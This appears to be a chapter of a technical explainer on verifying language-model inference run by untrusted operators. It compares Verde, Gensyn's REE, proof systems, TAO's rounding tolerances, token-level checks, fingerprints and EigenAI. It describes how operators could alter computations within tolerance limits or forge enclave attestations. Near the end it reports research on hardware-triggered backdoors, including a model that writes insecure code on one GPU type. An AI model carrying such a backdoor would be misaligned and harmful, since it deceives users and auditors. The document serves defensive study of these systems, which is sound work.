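C[i, j] = A[i, 1] × B[1, j] + A[i, 2] × B[2, j] + … + A[i, K] × B[K, j]

RepOps lets a GPU calculate the entries of C in parallel and in any order, because they don't affect one another. Within each entry, it always adds the products in order from 1 to K. It also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the sine, which GPUs otherwise calculate in slightly different ways.

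This leaves some of the GPU's parallel processors idle. Arun and colleagues report in their introduction that large matrix multiplications take under 30% longer, but their detailed results show a slowdown of about 35% on one GPU and 60% to 70% on another. The slowdown for complete models varies even more.

| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
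| Llama, 1 billion | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

The usual figure for RepOps's computing overhead, around 60%, comes from the 1-billion-parameter model on the better GPU. Two such runs take as much computing as 3.2 ordinary ones, and two runs of the larger model take as much as four. All these tests used 32-bit numbers, but commercial services mostly use 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory, so the overhead compared with a commercial service would be higher. The 2025 version also worked only on models that fit on one GPU.

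### What Gensyn offered by late 2026

Gensyn has since turned RepOps into a product, the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE). Version 0.8.0, the current release in late November 2026, runs open models of up to 72 billion parameters and can split them across several GPUs while keeping the output bit-identical. It also supports 16-bit numbers, and its experimental mode for quantised models requires an H100.

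There are few figures for its speed. In release notes of 20 April 2026, Gensyn reported cutting the overhead of reproducible mode by a factor of three but did not give the original overhead. If it started at the 58% in the table, it would now be about 20%. In its documentation, Gensyn describes this mode only as "slightly slower" than the others.

Each run produces the model's answer and a receipt. According to Gensyn's *Receipts*, this file contains hashes of the model's configuration, the prompt, the settings and the output, and identifies the exact published version of the model. Validating a receipt means recalculating the hashes from the data in the file. This detects little more than damage to the file, because an operator could write a false answer into a receipt and calculate matching hashes. Verifying a receipt means running the model again and comparing the output. Ortega, Decker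 and Boneville describe this independent re-run as the point of the system in *Introducing REE*.

REE does not run an agent's tools, and a receipt does not show that a tool's answer was true or complete. Gensyn advises developers to record those answers themselves so that somebody can replay them.

Software updates can also make an honest operator look dishonest. Version 0.8.0 changed the results of one calculation for texts longer than 256 tokens, so a receipt from version 0.7.0 may fail when a challenger verifies it with the newer software. If money depends on the outcome, the parties have to agree on the version in advance and keep it available until the challenge window closes.

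Parts of REE are proprietary, and users download them from Gensyn. The operator and the challenger therefore run the same closed software, and a bug in it would give both the same wrong answer. Equal hashes show that two runs agree, which is good evidence against cheating but does not rule out such a bug.

REE verifies a run by repeating all of it, and its documentation doesn't describe Verde's search for a single faulty operation. Gensyn's main network went live on 22 April 2026 with Delphi, a platform for information markets, as its first application, according to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*. Auditable training was then on the roadmap for the third quarter. Gensyn's documentation lists its earlier networks for shared training as inactive, so the part of Verde designed for training seems to have had little use so far.

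### Cryptographic proofs are no longer 10,000 times dearer

A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a second provider. The operator runs the model, then generates a proof that the committed weights and the prompt produce this answer. The client checks the proof without re-running the model, and a false answer has practically no chance of passing.

Arun and colleagues rejected this option because proving a computation took at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. They mention a model with 125 million parameters for which proving a single pass took over a minute.

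By late 2026, that estimate was out of date. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, a model about 250 times as large, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving took 50 times as long as running the model in Solberg's own software, and about 90 times as long as running it in a faster standard system with 8-bit numbers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only part of its weights for each token, proving took 17 to 21 times as long as running.

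Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents another system, FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion for each token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, says that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a fast commercial setup takes to read the same text. Unlike Verde, FlashProve offers zero-knowledge proofs, which don't reveal the weights, so the owner of a closed model could use them. By default, however, each proof covers only one token of the answer. A Sable proof covers the whole answer, including the random choices, but each proof leaks a little about the weights, so Sable suits open models.

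Verde is still cheaper. Two reproducible runs cost about three or four times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 17 to 50 times for Sable, although the two papers use different baselines. But the gap is now roughly a factor of 4 to 16, while Arun and colleagues had expected a factor of thousands. Solberg calculates that a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, which is negligible for a trading client placing a $10,000 order. An agent that made 300 such requests a day would pay about $19 a day for proofs.

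In return, the client doesn't need to find an honest second provider or wait for a challenge window to close. A single processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds. The main limit is the length of the text. A run of 16,384 tokens took over six minutes to prove, and one of 32,000 tokens exceeded the GPU's memory. An agent that reads several news articles before each decision could easily need more.

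Sable and FlashProve also avoid the rounding problem by replacing floating-point numbers with whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order. This changes the model slightly. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The change probably does little damage to the model's abilities, since whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. But the operator has to serve the altered model to clients, because the proof doesn't apply to the original.

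Song considers this a fundamental weakness because commercial services run on floating-point numbers, and an honest service may be unable to prove what its system wrote. Song's design instead proves randomly chosen parts of the original run and accepts small rounding differences. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

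## TAO: disputes that allow for rounding differences

Verde makes honest runs agree by fixing the order in which every GPU adds, which slowed the models in its tests by 58% or more. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator run the model with the GPU maker's normal software, without changing the GPU's arithmetic. If a challenger gets different numbers, the system checks whether rounding could explain the difference. The operator loses its stake only if rounding could not explain it.

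TAO limits how much results may differ for each operation in the model, such as a matrix multiplication. If the limits are too tight, honest operators will lose disputes, and if they are too loose, a dishonest operator can change the agent's decision without exceeding any of them.

### From commitment to verdict

1. Setup. The model's owner publishes the Merkle roots of the weights and of the graph of operations, together with the limits for each operation.
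2. Optimistic run. The operator runs the model and posts a hash that covers both roots, the input, the output, and details such as the GPU type and number format. If nobody objects within the challenge window, the result becomes final and the operator receives its fee.
3. Narrowing. If a challenger re-runs the model and finds too large a difference, the two sides search for the operation responsible.
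4. Judgement. A mathematical check or a committee decides whether the operator's result for that one operation is acceptable.

The models in the tests had between 1,000 and 5,000 operations. Suppose the trading agent's model has 4,096, and the operator splits the disputed part into eight in each round.

| Round | Operations in dispute | Operations in each of the eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 512 |
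| 2 | 512 | 64 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |

Truebit's halving would need 12 rounds. Yao and colleagues recommend splitting into 8 to 12 parts, since more parts save little further time.

For each part, the operator posts hashes of its inputs and outputs, with Merkle proofs that the part belongs to the published model. Rounding makes almost every hash differ between two GPUs even when both run the model correctly, so TAO can't locate the dispute by looking for the first hash that differs, as Verde's referee does. The challenger instead compares the numbers behind the hashes and names the first part whose outputs differ by more than the limits allow. By naming it, the challenger accepts all the earlier parts, so both sides agree on the inputs to the disputed one.

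### How far rounding can move a sum

TAO has two kinds of limit. One follows from the rules of computer arithmetic, and the other from measurements on real GPUs.

Take a sum of *n* numbers in FP32, the usual 32-bit floating-point format. Each addition can be wrong by at most a fraction *u* of its result, where *u* = 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. In the worst case, every rounding error pushes the total in the same direction. If *s* is the exact sum and *ŝ* is the computer's, then

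|ŝ − s| ≤ γ × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴.

Real rounding errors go up as well as down, so most of them cancel. If they are independent and average zero, a smaller factor is very likely to be enough:

γ̃ = exp(λ√(n − 1) × u + (n − 1)u² / (1 − u)) − 1

The number λ sets the level of confidence. Yao and colleagues use λ = 4, which gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the same sum, 16 times tighter than the worst case. This limit holds with a probability of at least

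1 − 2 × exp(−λ²(1 − u)² / 2)

or 99.93%. If the 4,096 numbers have absolute values that add up to 1,000, the worst-case limit allows an error of 0.24 and the probabilistic one an error of 0.015.

The 99.93% guarantee applies to a single sum, but a matrix multiplication can produce a million sums. About 670 of them could fall outside the limit without contradicting the guarantee, and one is enough to convict the operator. This is unlikely to happen to an honest operator because honest rounding errors are usually much smaller than the limit. Still, a result outside the probabilistic limit is strong evidence of cheating but not quite proof.

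Many operations involve several steps. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, subtracts the largest score, takes exponentials, adds them up and divides. For each step *f* with inputs *xᵢ* that already carry errors *εᵢ*, TAO uses

error ≤ Σ |∂f/∂xᵢ| × εᵢ + u × |f|

The sum carries earlier errors forward, each multiplied by the step's sensitivity to that input, and the last term adds the new rounding error. TAO stops this calculation at the end of each operation. Continuing it through thousands of operations would give a limit too wide to be useful, so the two sides have to isolate one operation before anybody applies the limit.

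### Limits measured on four GPUs

For two of the language models tested, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the rounding differences between real GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the differences that occur on honest hardware. They ran each model on 50 inputs, using four types of NVIDIA GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100), and compared the results of every operation between every pair of GPUs.

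TAO sorts the differences by size and records percentiles, such as the median and the maximum. It does not set a fixed limit for each number in an operation's output because the output's shape changes with the length of the text. The threshold for each percentile is the largest value seen there, multiplied by three for safety. Suppose the largest median difference seen for an operation was 1 millionth and the largest maximum was 8 millionths. The thresholds are then 3 and 24 millionths. An operator that shifted every number by 20 millionths would stay under the threshold for the maximum but exceed the one for the median.

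TAO checks the two kinds of limit differently. A theoretical limit can be calculated, so the operator can submit a proof that its result lies within the limit, and a smart contract can check the proof. A measured threshold is based only on how four GPUs behaved on 50 inputs, and applying it requires someone to run the disputed operation and compare the results. The contract can't do this itself, and neither side can be trusted to do it, so TAO has each member of a committee re-run the operation and vote. Re-running one operation takes little compute, but a dishonest majority could wrongly clear or convict an operator. Verde's client, by contrast, needs only one honest provider.

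The committee's pay could also bias it toward convicting. In TAO's random audits, each member gets a fee if the committee clears the operator and a share of the confiscated stake if it convicts. If the fee is $1 and ten members would share $10,000, each earns $999 more if the committee convicts. Fixed pay, which the paper also describes, would avoid this.

Somebody also has to keep the thresholds up to date, because a new GPU or software library can round in ways that nobody has measured. If the trading operator trained the model itself, it would also publish the thresholds, so the client would need an independent party to repeat the measurements. This is possible because the weights are public.

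### Attacks that stay inside the limits

Yao and colleagues tested whether a dishonest operator could change a model's decision without exceeding any limit. The operator knows the model, the input and all the limits. It can slightly alter the result of every operation, but it can't change the weights or the graph, because the Merkle roots would reveal the change. An optimisation program looks for many small alterations that together raise the score of a target answer, and trims any that exceed the limit.

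The researchers attacked ResNet-152 on image classification, BERT-large on classifying texts by topic, and Qwen3-8B on predicting the next token of a web page. For each input, they chose five target answers, one from each of five score bands ranging from just below the model's own choice to far below it. They made 1,250 attempts against the measured thresholds and 2,500 against the theoretical limits. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the five bands.

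| Limit | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical, worst-case | 0% | 14.6% to 58.6% | 6.4% to 12.6% |
| Theoretical, probabilistic | 0% | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case limit is clearly too loose for language models. The probabilistic limit is much better, but an operator that could flip 2.4% of its chosen predictions would only have to wait for a suitable prediction. This weakness is the main argument for a committee, despite the extra trust it requires.

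TAO's measured thresholds stopped every attack, even when set at three times the observed rounding differences. That multiple seems to be TAO's normal setting rather than an extra margin, since the paper uses the same symbol for both. TAO also raised no false disputes in honest runs on 1,000 inputs.

#### Why the zeros may not carry over to a trading decision

The attacks on Qwen3-8B had difficult targets. The researchers picked each target at random from a band covering a fifth of the model's possible output tokens, or tens of thousands of tokens. Even in the closest band, the published averages imply that a typical target was about 18 points behind the top-scoring token in the model's raw scores. When allowed three times the measured rounding differences, the failed attacks still closed about 2 points of that gap.

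A gap of 2 points means that the model gives the winning token about seven times the probability of the other token (e² ≈ 7.4). A dishonest trading operator would choose its target token rather than aim for a random one. It would wait for an evening when the model gave "hold" a probability of 60% and "buy" 10%, a gap of 1.8 points, and try to push "buy" ahead. The experiment doesn't rule out such an attack, though it could still fail because small alterations may move the scores of two plausible words together.

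Yao and colleagues also argue that targeted attacks are unprofitable, because finding the alterations costs far more than the fee for running the model. That holds for an operator whose only income is the fee, but the trading operator might earn a few cents for the run and thousands of dollars from the resulting trade.

Tolerated errors might also add up. Yao and colleagues found that the average difference between GPUs stayed roughly level from a model's first operation to its last, so honest errors don't seem to accumulate. However, they give no proof of how tolerated errors combine across a whole model. An attacker can choose errors that all favour the same answer, instead of the random ones that honest computation produces. The only evidence on how much such errors can change the model's output comes from attacks that people have tried.

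#### Wrongful convictions

Zero false disputes in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. By the paper's formula, an honest operator loses on average

ε × S

per result, where ε is the chance of a wrongful conviction and S is the amount confiscated. If S is $100,000 and the operator earns 5 cents per result, ε has to be below one in two million for honest work to be profitable. A test of 1,000 runs can't come close to establishing this. Multiplying the thresholds by a larger number would protect honest operators better, but it would also give attackers more room.

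### What TAO costs

Yao and colleagues report that TAO adds 0.3% to the running time of Qwen3-8B when there is no dispute. This figure compares two FP32 runs, one with the settings that make the software more predictable and one without. It can fairly be compared with the results for RepOps, which was also tested in FP32. But it doesn't include the slowdown from using FP32 instead of the shorter formats usual in commercial services, so an ordinary service that adopted TAO would slow down by much more.

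In a dispute, the challenger's search takes 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model, on top of the re-run that revealed the problem. The range is wide because some parts of a model contain much heavier operations than others.

The prototype used a test version of Ethereum to record commitments and run disputes. Posting a result took about 226,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation, and a dispute took about 2 million. If a million gas costs $3 (the price varies a lot), a result costs 68 cents to post and a dispute costs about $6. That is cheap for a dispute over a $10,000 trade. But an agent that called its model 300 times a day would pay about $200 a day to post its results, even if nobody disputed any of them. TAO doesn't depend on a blockchain, so a client and operator who both trusted a third party to keep the records could avoid most of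 this cost.

### Why 16-bit models are harder to check

In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how well a tolerance can separate tampering from rounding errors at different precisions. They altered a model's intermediate results just enough to change its output, then compared the size of these alterations with honest rounding errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, many of the alterations were about as small as the honest errors, so no threshold could separate them reliably. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the honest errors were far smaller than even the smallest alteration. They conclude that FP32 is the minimum precision for checking a model's answers.

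The TAO paper adds that an operator would rarely have time to calculate such an alteration while a user waits for a reply. This offers little protection to the trading client, who receives one list each evening and wouldn't notice if the operator spent an hour on the calculation.

A challenger can't get around rounding differences by checking a 16-bit service in FP32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares runs of a small model, TinyLlama-1.1B, set to always choose the most probable token. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical answers. But when the same bfloat16 weights were run in bfloat16 and FP32 arithmetic, only 42% of the answers matched, so a challenger using FP32 would disagree with an honest operator more than half the time.

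TAO could in principle cover a 16-bit model if the owner declared the format in advance and measured new thresholds for it. Yao and colleagues haven't tested this, and the results of Jin, Zhang and colleagues suggest that TAO would be considerably less secure with such a model.

### When one token changes the rest of the answer

The attacks on Qwen3-8B involved a single token, but an agent's answer may contain hundreds. Solberg notes that changing one token alters everything after it. If two honest machines choose the same token 99.9% of the time, the chance that they agree on every token of a 500-token answer is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%.

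The problem is probably worse for models that write out long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and reports that these models varied more than others. The two most probable next tokens in these models often have nearly equal probabilities.

Yao and colleagues discuss this problem but did not run experiments on it. They propose that the two sides first find the earliest step at which their runs differ, and then search within that step as before. If two tokens are nearly tied, a rule published in advance would choose between them, for example by taking the first in alphabetical order.

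This rule helps with most near-ties but creates a new borderline case. Suppose it applies whenever two scores are within 0.001 of each other, and "hold" is slightly ahead of "buy". One honest machine calculates a gap of 0.00099, applies the rule and picks "buy", while another calculates 0.00101 and picks "hold" because the rule doesn't apply. Lowering the 0.001 threshold makes such cases rarer, but the rule then covers fewer near-ties.

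The rule also covers only models that take the highest-scoring token. Many services instead choose at random among likely tokens, and a challenger then also needs the random seed. The paper's examples of multi-step work are text generation, image generation and training, and it doesn't discuss agents that use tools. For the trading agent, each call to the model could be a separate TAO result, with the prompt as its committed input. A challenger would then need other evidence that the agent's code had assembled the prompt correctly and that the prices in it were real.

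### Checking each token against the operator's own text

A challenger can feed the operator's answer into the model and check each token given the ones before it, instead of generating a new answer. An early difference then doesn't affect later checks, because both sides use the same preceding text for each token. This is also faster than generating an answer, since a model can process a finished text all at once.

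Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use this approach to compare operators with a trusted copy of the model. Their main method, Token-DiFR, works with random sampling as long as both sides know the seed. Many services sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. With the same seed, the checker can calculate the same random numbers. If it would have chosen token *a* and the operator chose *b*, it calculates

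δ = (ℓₐ + T × gₐ) − (ℓ_b + T × g_b)

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, g is the random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. If the tokens match, δ is zero. Suppose the checker's totals are 5.4 for "hold", 5.3 for "buy" and 1.2 for "sell". Rounding might explain why an operator wrote "buy", which is off by 0.1, but it is much harder to explain "sell", which is off by 4.2.

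Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with up to 30 billion parameters. Honest operators' output matched the checker's on over 98% of tokens. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish almost perfectly between the promised model and a copy quantised to 4 bits. Detecting smaller changes took more text, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when only the model's working memory was compressed to 8 bits. For one model, the basic version of the test couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

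The method is good at catching an operator that uses a cheaper model every day, because the evidence accumulates, but it is less effective against one that changes a single word in one evening's answer. If honest machines might disagree on 2% of tokens, a 500-token answer has about ten places where the operator could choose between two tokens that honest machines might produce. The operator could then have up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the answer available, although most would probably recommend the same trade.

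A failed test alone is also poor grounds for confiscating a stake. Karvonen and colleagues measured performance at a false alarm rate of 1%, at which an honest operator would fail one audit in a hundred. It makes more sense to use the test to decide which results to examine more closely.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

An operator can also supply a fingerprint, a short summary of the numbers the model computed while processing the text. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a fingerprint made from the largest of these numbers and their positions. The checker runs the model on the finished text and compares the resulting fingerprint with the operator's. Rounding changes the fingerprint only slightly, while using a different model usually changes it a lot.

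Karvonen and colleagues propose a smaller version, Activation-DiFR. The operator and the checker use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P, and each multiplies the model's internal numbers, *a*, by it:

f = P × a

The fingerprint compresses thousands of numbers into a few while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of them. The checker then measures how far apart the two results are, which gives evidence even when the tokens match. This method needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation, compared with 300 for Token-DiFR, and took 25% to 75% less data than existing methods.

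However, a fingerprint shows only that somebody ran the right model on the text, not that the model wrote it. The trading operator could write "buy 200 shares" itself, run the advertised model on that sentence, and send a perfect fingerprint. An operator trying to save money would gain nothing from this, because it would still have to run the expensive model. But an operator trying to sell its own shares would benefit, so the client would also need the token check.

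Clients can already try the token check on open models by asking the service to always choose the most probable token, which removes the need for a seed. A dishonest operator could notice such requests and use the genuine model only for those. To check ordinary requests, the client needs the operator to accept a seed and disclose how it samples.

### Closed models

TAO and these fingerprint methods require the checker to have the model's weights. Song points out that a customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the hidden instructions the provider may add to the prompt. Yao and colleagues suggest that an intermediary bound by regulation or contract could do the checking instead.

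Jin, Zhang and colleagues give this role to a TEE on the provider's side. Their system, AFTUNE, divides the model into blocks of layers. The provider runs the model on ordinary GPUs and sends the client hashes of the numbers that pass between blocks. The client later picks some blocks, and the TEE re-runs them and checks that the results match within a tolerance. The weights never leave the provider. If the client checks a share π of the blocks and the provider has cheated in *k* of them, the chance of detection is about

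1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

When the client checks 20% of the blocks, a provider that used the wrong model in ten blocks has an 89% chance of being caught, but one that altered a single block has only a 20% chance. The client could check every block when a decision is important, but it would still have to trust the TEE. A provider with physical access to the server could forge the verdict with an attack like TEE.fail, and AFTUNE's threat model excludes attacks on the TEE.

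Song's zero-knowledge proofs avoid the TEE but also rely on tolerances, which a provider could exploit to save money. When a model processes a long text, many earlier tokens influence the next one so little that ignoring them changes the result by less than rounding does. In tests on Qwen3-4B, Song estimated that a provider could skip at most 34% to 55% of the computation this way for texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Checking one additional intermediate value reduced this to between 19% and 37%. These are upper limits because they assume that the provider knows in advance which tokens it can ignore. The client would still pay for the skipped computation, but the answer would hardly change.

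### Weights designed to exploit rounding

The discussion so far assumes that no one has tampered with the model, but someone who controls its weights can use rounding differences to hide a backdoor that makes it behave differently on different hardware. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered image classifiers so that chosen pictures got different labels on different GPUs. This worked in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of GPUs in FP32, so higher precision did not prevent it. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to language models. Their version of Qwen3-4B was three times as likely to write insecure code on one type of hardware as on another.

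Nobody seems to have tried this attack against TAO, but its design has no obvious defence. If a model outputs "hold" on an A100 and "buy" on an H100, both outputs come from honest runs of the committed weights, and every operation stays within its limit. A trading operator that had trained the model could choose the output by choosing the GPU, and a challenger would have no grounds for a dispute. RepOps should prevent this, because it makes both GPUs produce the same output.

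## EigenAI: combining replay, stake and enclaves

TAO tolerates small rounding differences, and RepOps removes them on every type of GPU. EigenAI, Eigen Labs' service for running open language models, avoids them by having everyone use the same type of GPU. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that combines bit-identical re-runs with stakes and TEEs. The operator runs the model on ordinary machines and backs its answers with a deposit. If somebody disputes an answer, a committee re-runs the model inside enclaves, which are meant to keep the client's data secret. Eigen Labs built the service for agents whose decisions move money, such as trading bots and programs that judge how prediction markets should pay out.

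The deposits come from EigenLayer, a system for restaking. People who have already deposited ETH to help secure Ethereum can pledge the same ETH to back other services in return for extra income. A service that finds misconduct can confiscate some of the pledged ETH.

### One request, from prompt to verdict

Suppose the trading agent asks EigenAI's model what to buy.

1. The agent signs a request that fixes everything that could affect the answer: the container (identified by its hash), the GPU type, the driver version, the rule for choosing tokens and the random seed. The request can also include the Merkle root of any documents or tool results that the prompt refers to.
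2. The operator runs the model with these settings.
3. The operator signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the answer, the model's identifier and the GPU type.
4. It encrypts the full request and answer with EigenAI's public key, and posts them with the receipt to EigenDA, Eigen Labs' storage network.
5. The challenge window opens. Alves and colleagues don't specify how long it lasts.
6. Anyone can ask for a light audit, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers re-run the request. Nobody loses a deposit as a result.
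7. Anyone can instead file a full challenge. EigenAI then draws a committee of verifiers at random, weighted by their stakes, and each member starts an enclave with the approved container.
8. Several servers each hold a share of the private key. A server releases its share only to an enclave with a valid attestation report. The enclave assembles the key, decrypts the request, runs the model and compares its answer with the operator's, byte by byte.
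9. The committee votes. If at least two thirds of the members report a match, the answer stands. Otherwise the operator loses its stake, and the answer that most members got replaces the original.

Truebit and Verde search for a single faulty step because their referee can't repeat the whole computation. EigenAI's committee members have the same GPUs as the operator, so they repeat the whole request. This makes a dispute simpler but takes more computation, since a committee of 30 has to run the model 30 times.

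### Everyone on an H100

EigenAI's own GPU routines always add numbers in the same order, as RepOps does, but they add them in pairs. With eight numbers, four threads each add two neighbours, two threads each add two of those sums, and one thread adds the last two totals. This takes three rounds instead of the seven needed to add the numbers one after another. Threads never add to a shared total as they finish, because the order would then depend on timing.

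For some operations, EigenAI still uses cuBLAS, NVIDIA's standard library for matrix arithmetic, with its unpredictable options switched off. This works only because every machine has the same type of GPU. Alves and colleagues report that their routines reach 95% to 98% of cuBLAS's normal throughput, and that a complete model takes about 1.8% longer to answer. RepOps slowed inference by at least 58% in Verde's tests, but those tests used 32-bit numbers, whereas EigenAI's fastest routines work on quantised models.

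The 1.8% probably understates an operator's overhead. Alves and colleagues measured it with eight requests in a batch, but the service runs each request separately, according to EigenCloud's *EigenAI Overview*. (Eigen Labs markets these services as EigenCloud.) Commercial services process many requests together to make full use of a GPU, so an operator that doesn't would need many more GPUs to serve the same number of clients.

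The researchers tested whether runs were bit-identical by giving two H100 machines 1,000 prompts covering summarisation, reasoning and code. They hashed the prompt, the model's raw scores and the tokens together. Every hash matched over 10,000 runs. Results also stayed identical when the researchers changed the number of GPUs, varied the batch size by 20% or ran other jobs on the same GPU.

None of the results from an A100 matched those from an H100. The raw scores differed by about one part in ten million, so many of the answers may still have contained the same words, but any difference changes the hash. A challenger therefore needs an H100, as well as the right driver. Many companies rent out H100s, so this isn't a serious obstacle during a challenge window. Meeting these requirements would be harder for someone re-examining a prediction market's verdict ten years later.

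During testing, some runs differed because of faulty memory. EigenAI now requires operators to turn on error-correcting memory, which repairs most such faults. Without it, an honest operator with one bad memory chip could lose its stake. Even with no failures in 10,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.03%, and the test used only two machines, too few to estimate how often hardware faults occur across hundreds.

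None of the reported tests compares an ordinary run with a run inside an enclave, though every full challenge depends on that comparison. The results would probably match, because a GPU's confidential mode encrypts the data on its way to the chip and shouldn't change the arithmetic. Someone should still test this, since stakes depend on it.

### Detecting a fraud and proving it

One honest re-run is enough to detect a false answer, as Alves and colleagues say. The agent that sent the request knows the prompt and the answer, so it can repeat the run on a rented H100 and compare the two answers.

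Outsiders can't reproduce an inference because they see only hashes and encrypted data. Alves and colleagues give auditors a procedure for reproducing "any inference", but it requires the prompt, which auditors cannot read according to the paper's own table. A public watchdog can therefore only request audits at random. This deters fraud to some extent, but much less than the open scrutiny that Truebit relies on.

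EigenAI's committee votes on whether fraud occurred, so one honest member can't prove it alone, whereas one honest provider is enough in Verde. The design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of all verifiers' stake.

The voting rule makes it easier for colluding committee members to convict an honest operator than to save a dishonest one. Anything short of a two-thirds match counts against the operator, so they need two thirds of the votes to save a dishonest operator but just over one third to convict an honest one. On a committee of 30, eleven false votes would be enough to convict. If 20% of the verifiers were dishonest, a randomly drawn committee of 30 would include at least eleven of them about 2.6% of the time.

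As in TAO's random audits, committee members also have a reason to convict, because they receive part of the confiscated stake. One remedy would be to have the enclave sign each vote, so that a member would have to break its TEE to cast a false one. Alves and colleagues don't mention such a signature.

EigenAI suggests that, as a last resort, restakers could agree on a fork, continuing with a version of the records in which the colluding verifiers lose their stakes. But the restakers would first have to know which answer was right, and the evidence is encrypted. The client could publish its prompt and answer to convince them, though this might reveal a trading client's strategy.

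Alves and colleagues also misstate how often challenges must succeed to deter fraud. They give the threshold as G/S, where G is the gain and S the stake, but their payoff formula is the one used for Truebit, so it should be G/(G + S). For a $10,000 fraud with $100,000 at stake, the two thresholds are close, at 10% and 9.1%. But for twenty such frauds at once against the same stake, G/S is 200% instead of 66.7%, which would mean that no amount of checking could deter them. G/S is always the higher of the two, so using it wouldn't lead anyone to check too little.

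### What the operator can read

Alves and colleagues list who can see the client's unencrypted data at each stage. They say the operator "never sees plaintext" because it encrypts everything. This can't be right for the design as described, because the operator needs the prompt in readable form to run the model and must have the answer before encrypting it.

The claim would hold if the operator also ran the model inside an attested enclave. A receipt can include an attestation report, but the design doesn't require one. Without an enclave, the encryption hides the trading agent's requests from the public and the storage network, but not from the operator, who could read "buy 200 shares" and buy some first. Re-running the request wouldn't reveal this, because the model's answer is genuine.

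EigenCloud was more candid about this in its announcement of the service. It explained that Eigen Labs keeps requests and responses for debugging during the trial phase and hopes to make them inaccessible to the operator later.

### What a forged attestation would unlock

The enclaves in EigenAI are meant to keep the data secret and ensure that the model runs correctly. An attacker who could forge attestation reports, as the TEE.fail researchers did, would find the secrecy much easier to defeat than the guarantee of correct execution.

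The attacker would send the key servers forged reports containing the hash of the approved container. Once enough servers had released their shares, the attacker could assemble EigenAI's private key on an ordinary computer and decrypt the log. One key covers every request made during a given period, so this would expose the prompts and answers of all clients, including those whose results nobody had disputed. The theft might go unnoticed because it doesn't change any results.

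An attacker who forges reports would still need to control over a third of the committee to convict an honest operator, or two thirds to clear a dishonest one, because forged reports don't add votes. A member with a forged report could vote without running the model, but a dishonest member could probably do that anyway.

EigenAI replaces the key from time to time, and its servers do not release shares of old keys. This protects records encrypted with keys retired before the attacker arrived. But an attacker who already has a key can still read everything encrypted with it, since the ciphertexts are public and anyone may have kept copies. A separate key for each request, released only when somebody challenges that request, would limit the damage. EigenAI could also require custody endorsements for the verifiers' machines. That would exclude verifiers who run a server in their own building,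 but they are the ones best placed to carry out such an attack.

### Recording what the tools returned

An agent's prompt often contains information from the web, which may have changed by the time somebody re-runs the request. Suppose the trading agent looks up a share price at 10:00 and gets $50, and a challenger re-runs the request at 15:00, when the price is $43. If the challenger looks up the price again, the model will receive a different prompt and may well give a different answer, even if the operator was honest.

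The re-run therefore has to use the recorded $50. EigenAI treats tool results as part of the request, and the Merkle root in the request prevents anyone from changing them later. A challenge then tests whether the model gives this answer when it receives this text, so a forged price would still pass, as with Verde.

Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of outside calls to the receipts. What a log proves depends on who signs it. If the agent's operator signs it, the signature shows only that the log hasn't changed since. If an exchange signs its own prices, or the agent uses something like the Web Proofs described earlier, the client also learns where the price came from. In a post on its plans for agents, EigenCloud describes EigenDA as verifying the data that an agent consumed. A storage network can show that the data hasn't changed since someone posted it, but not that it was correct.

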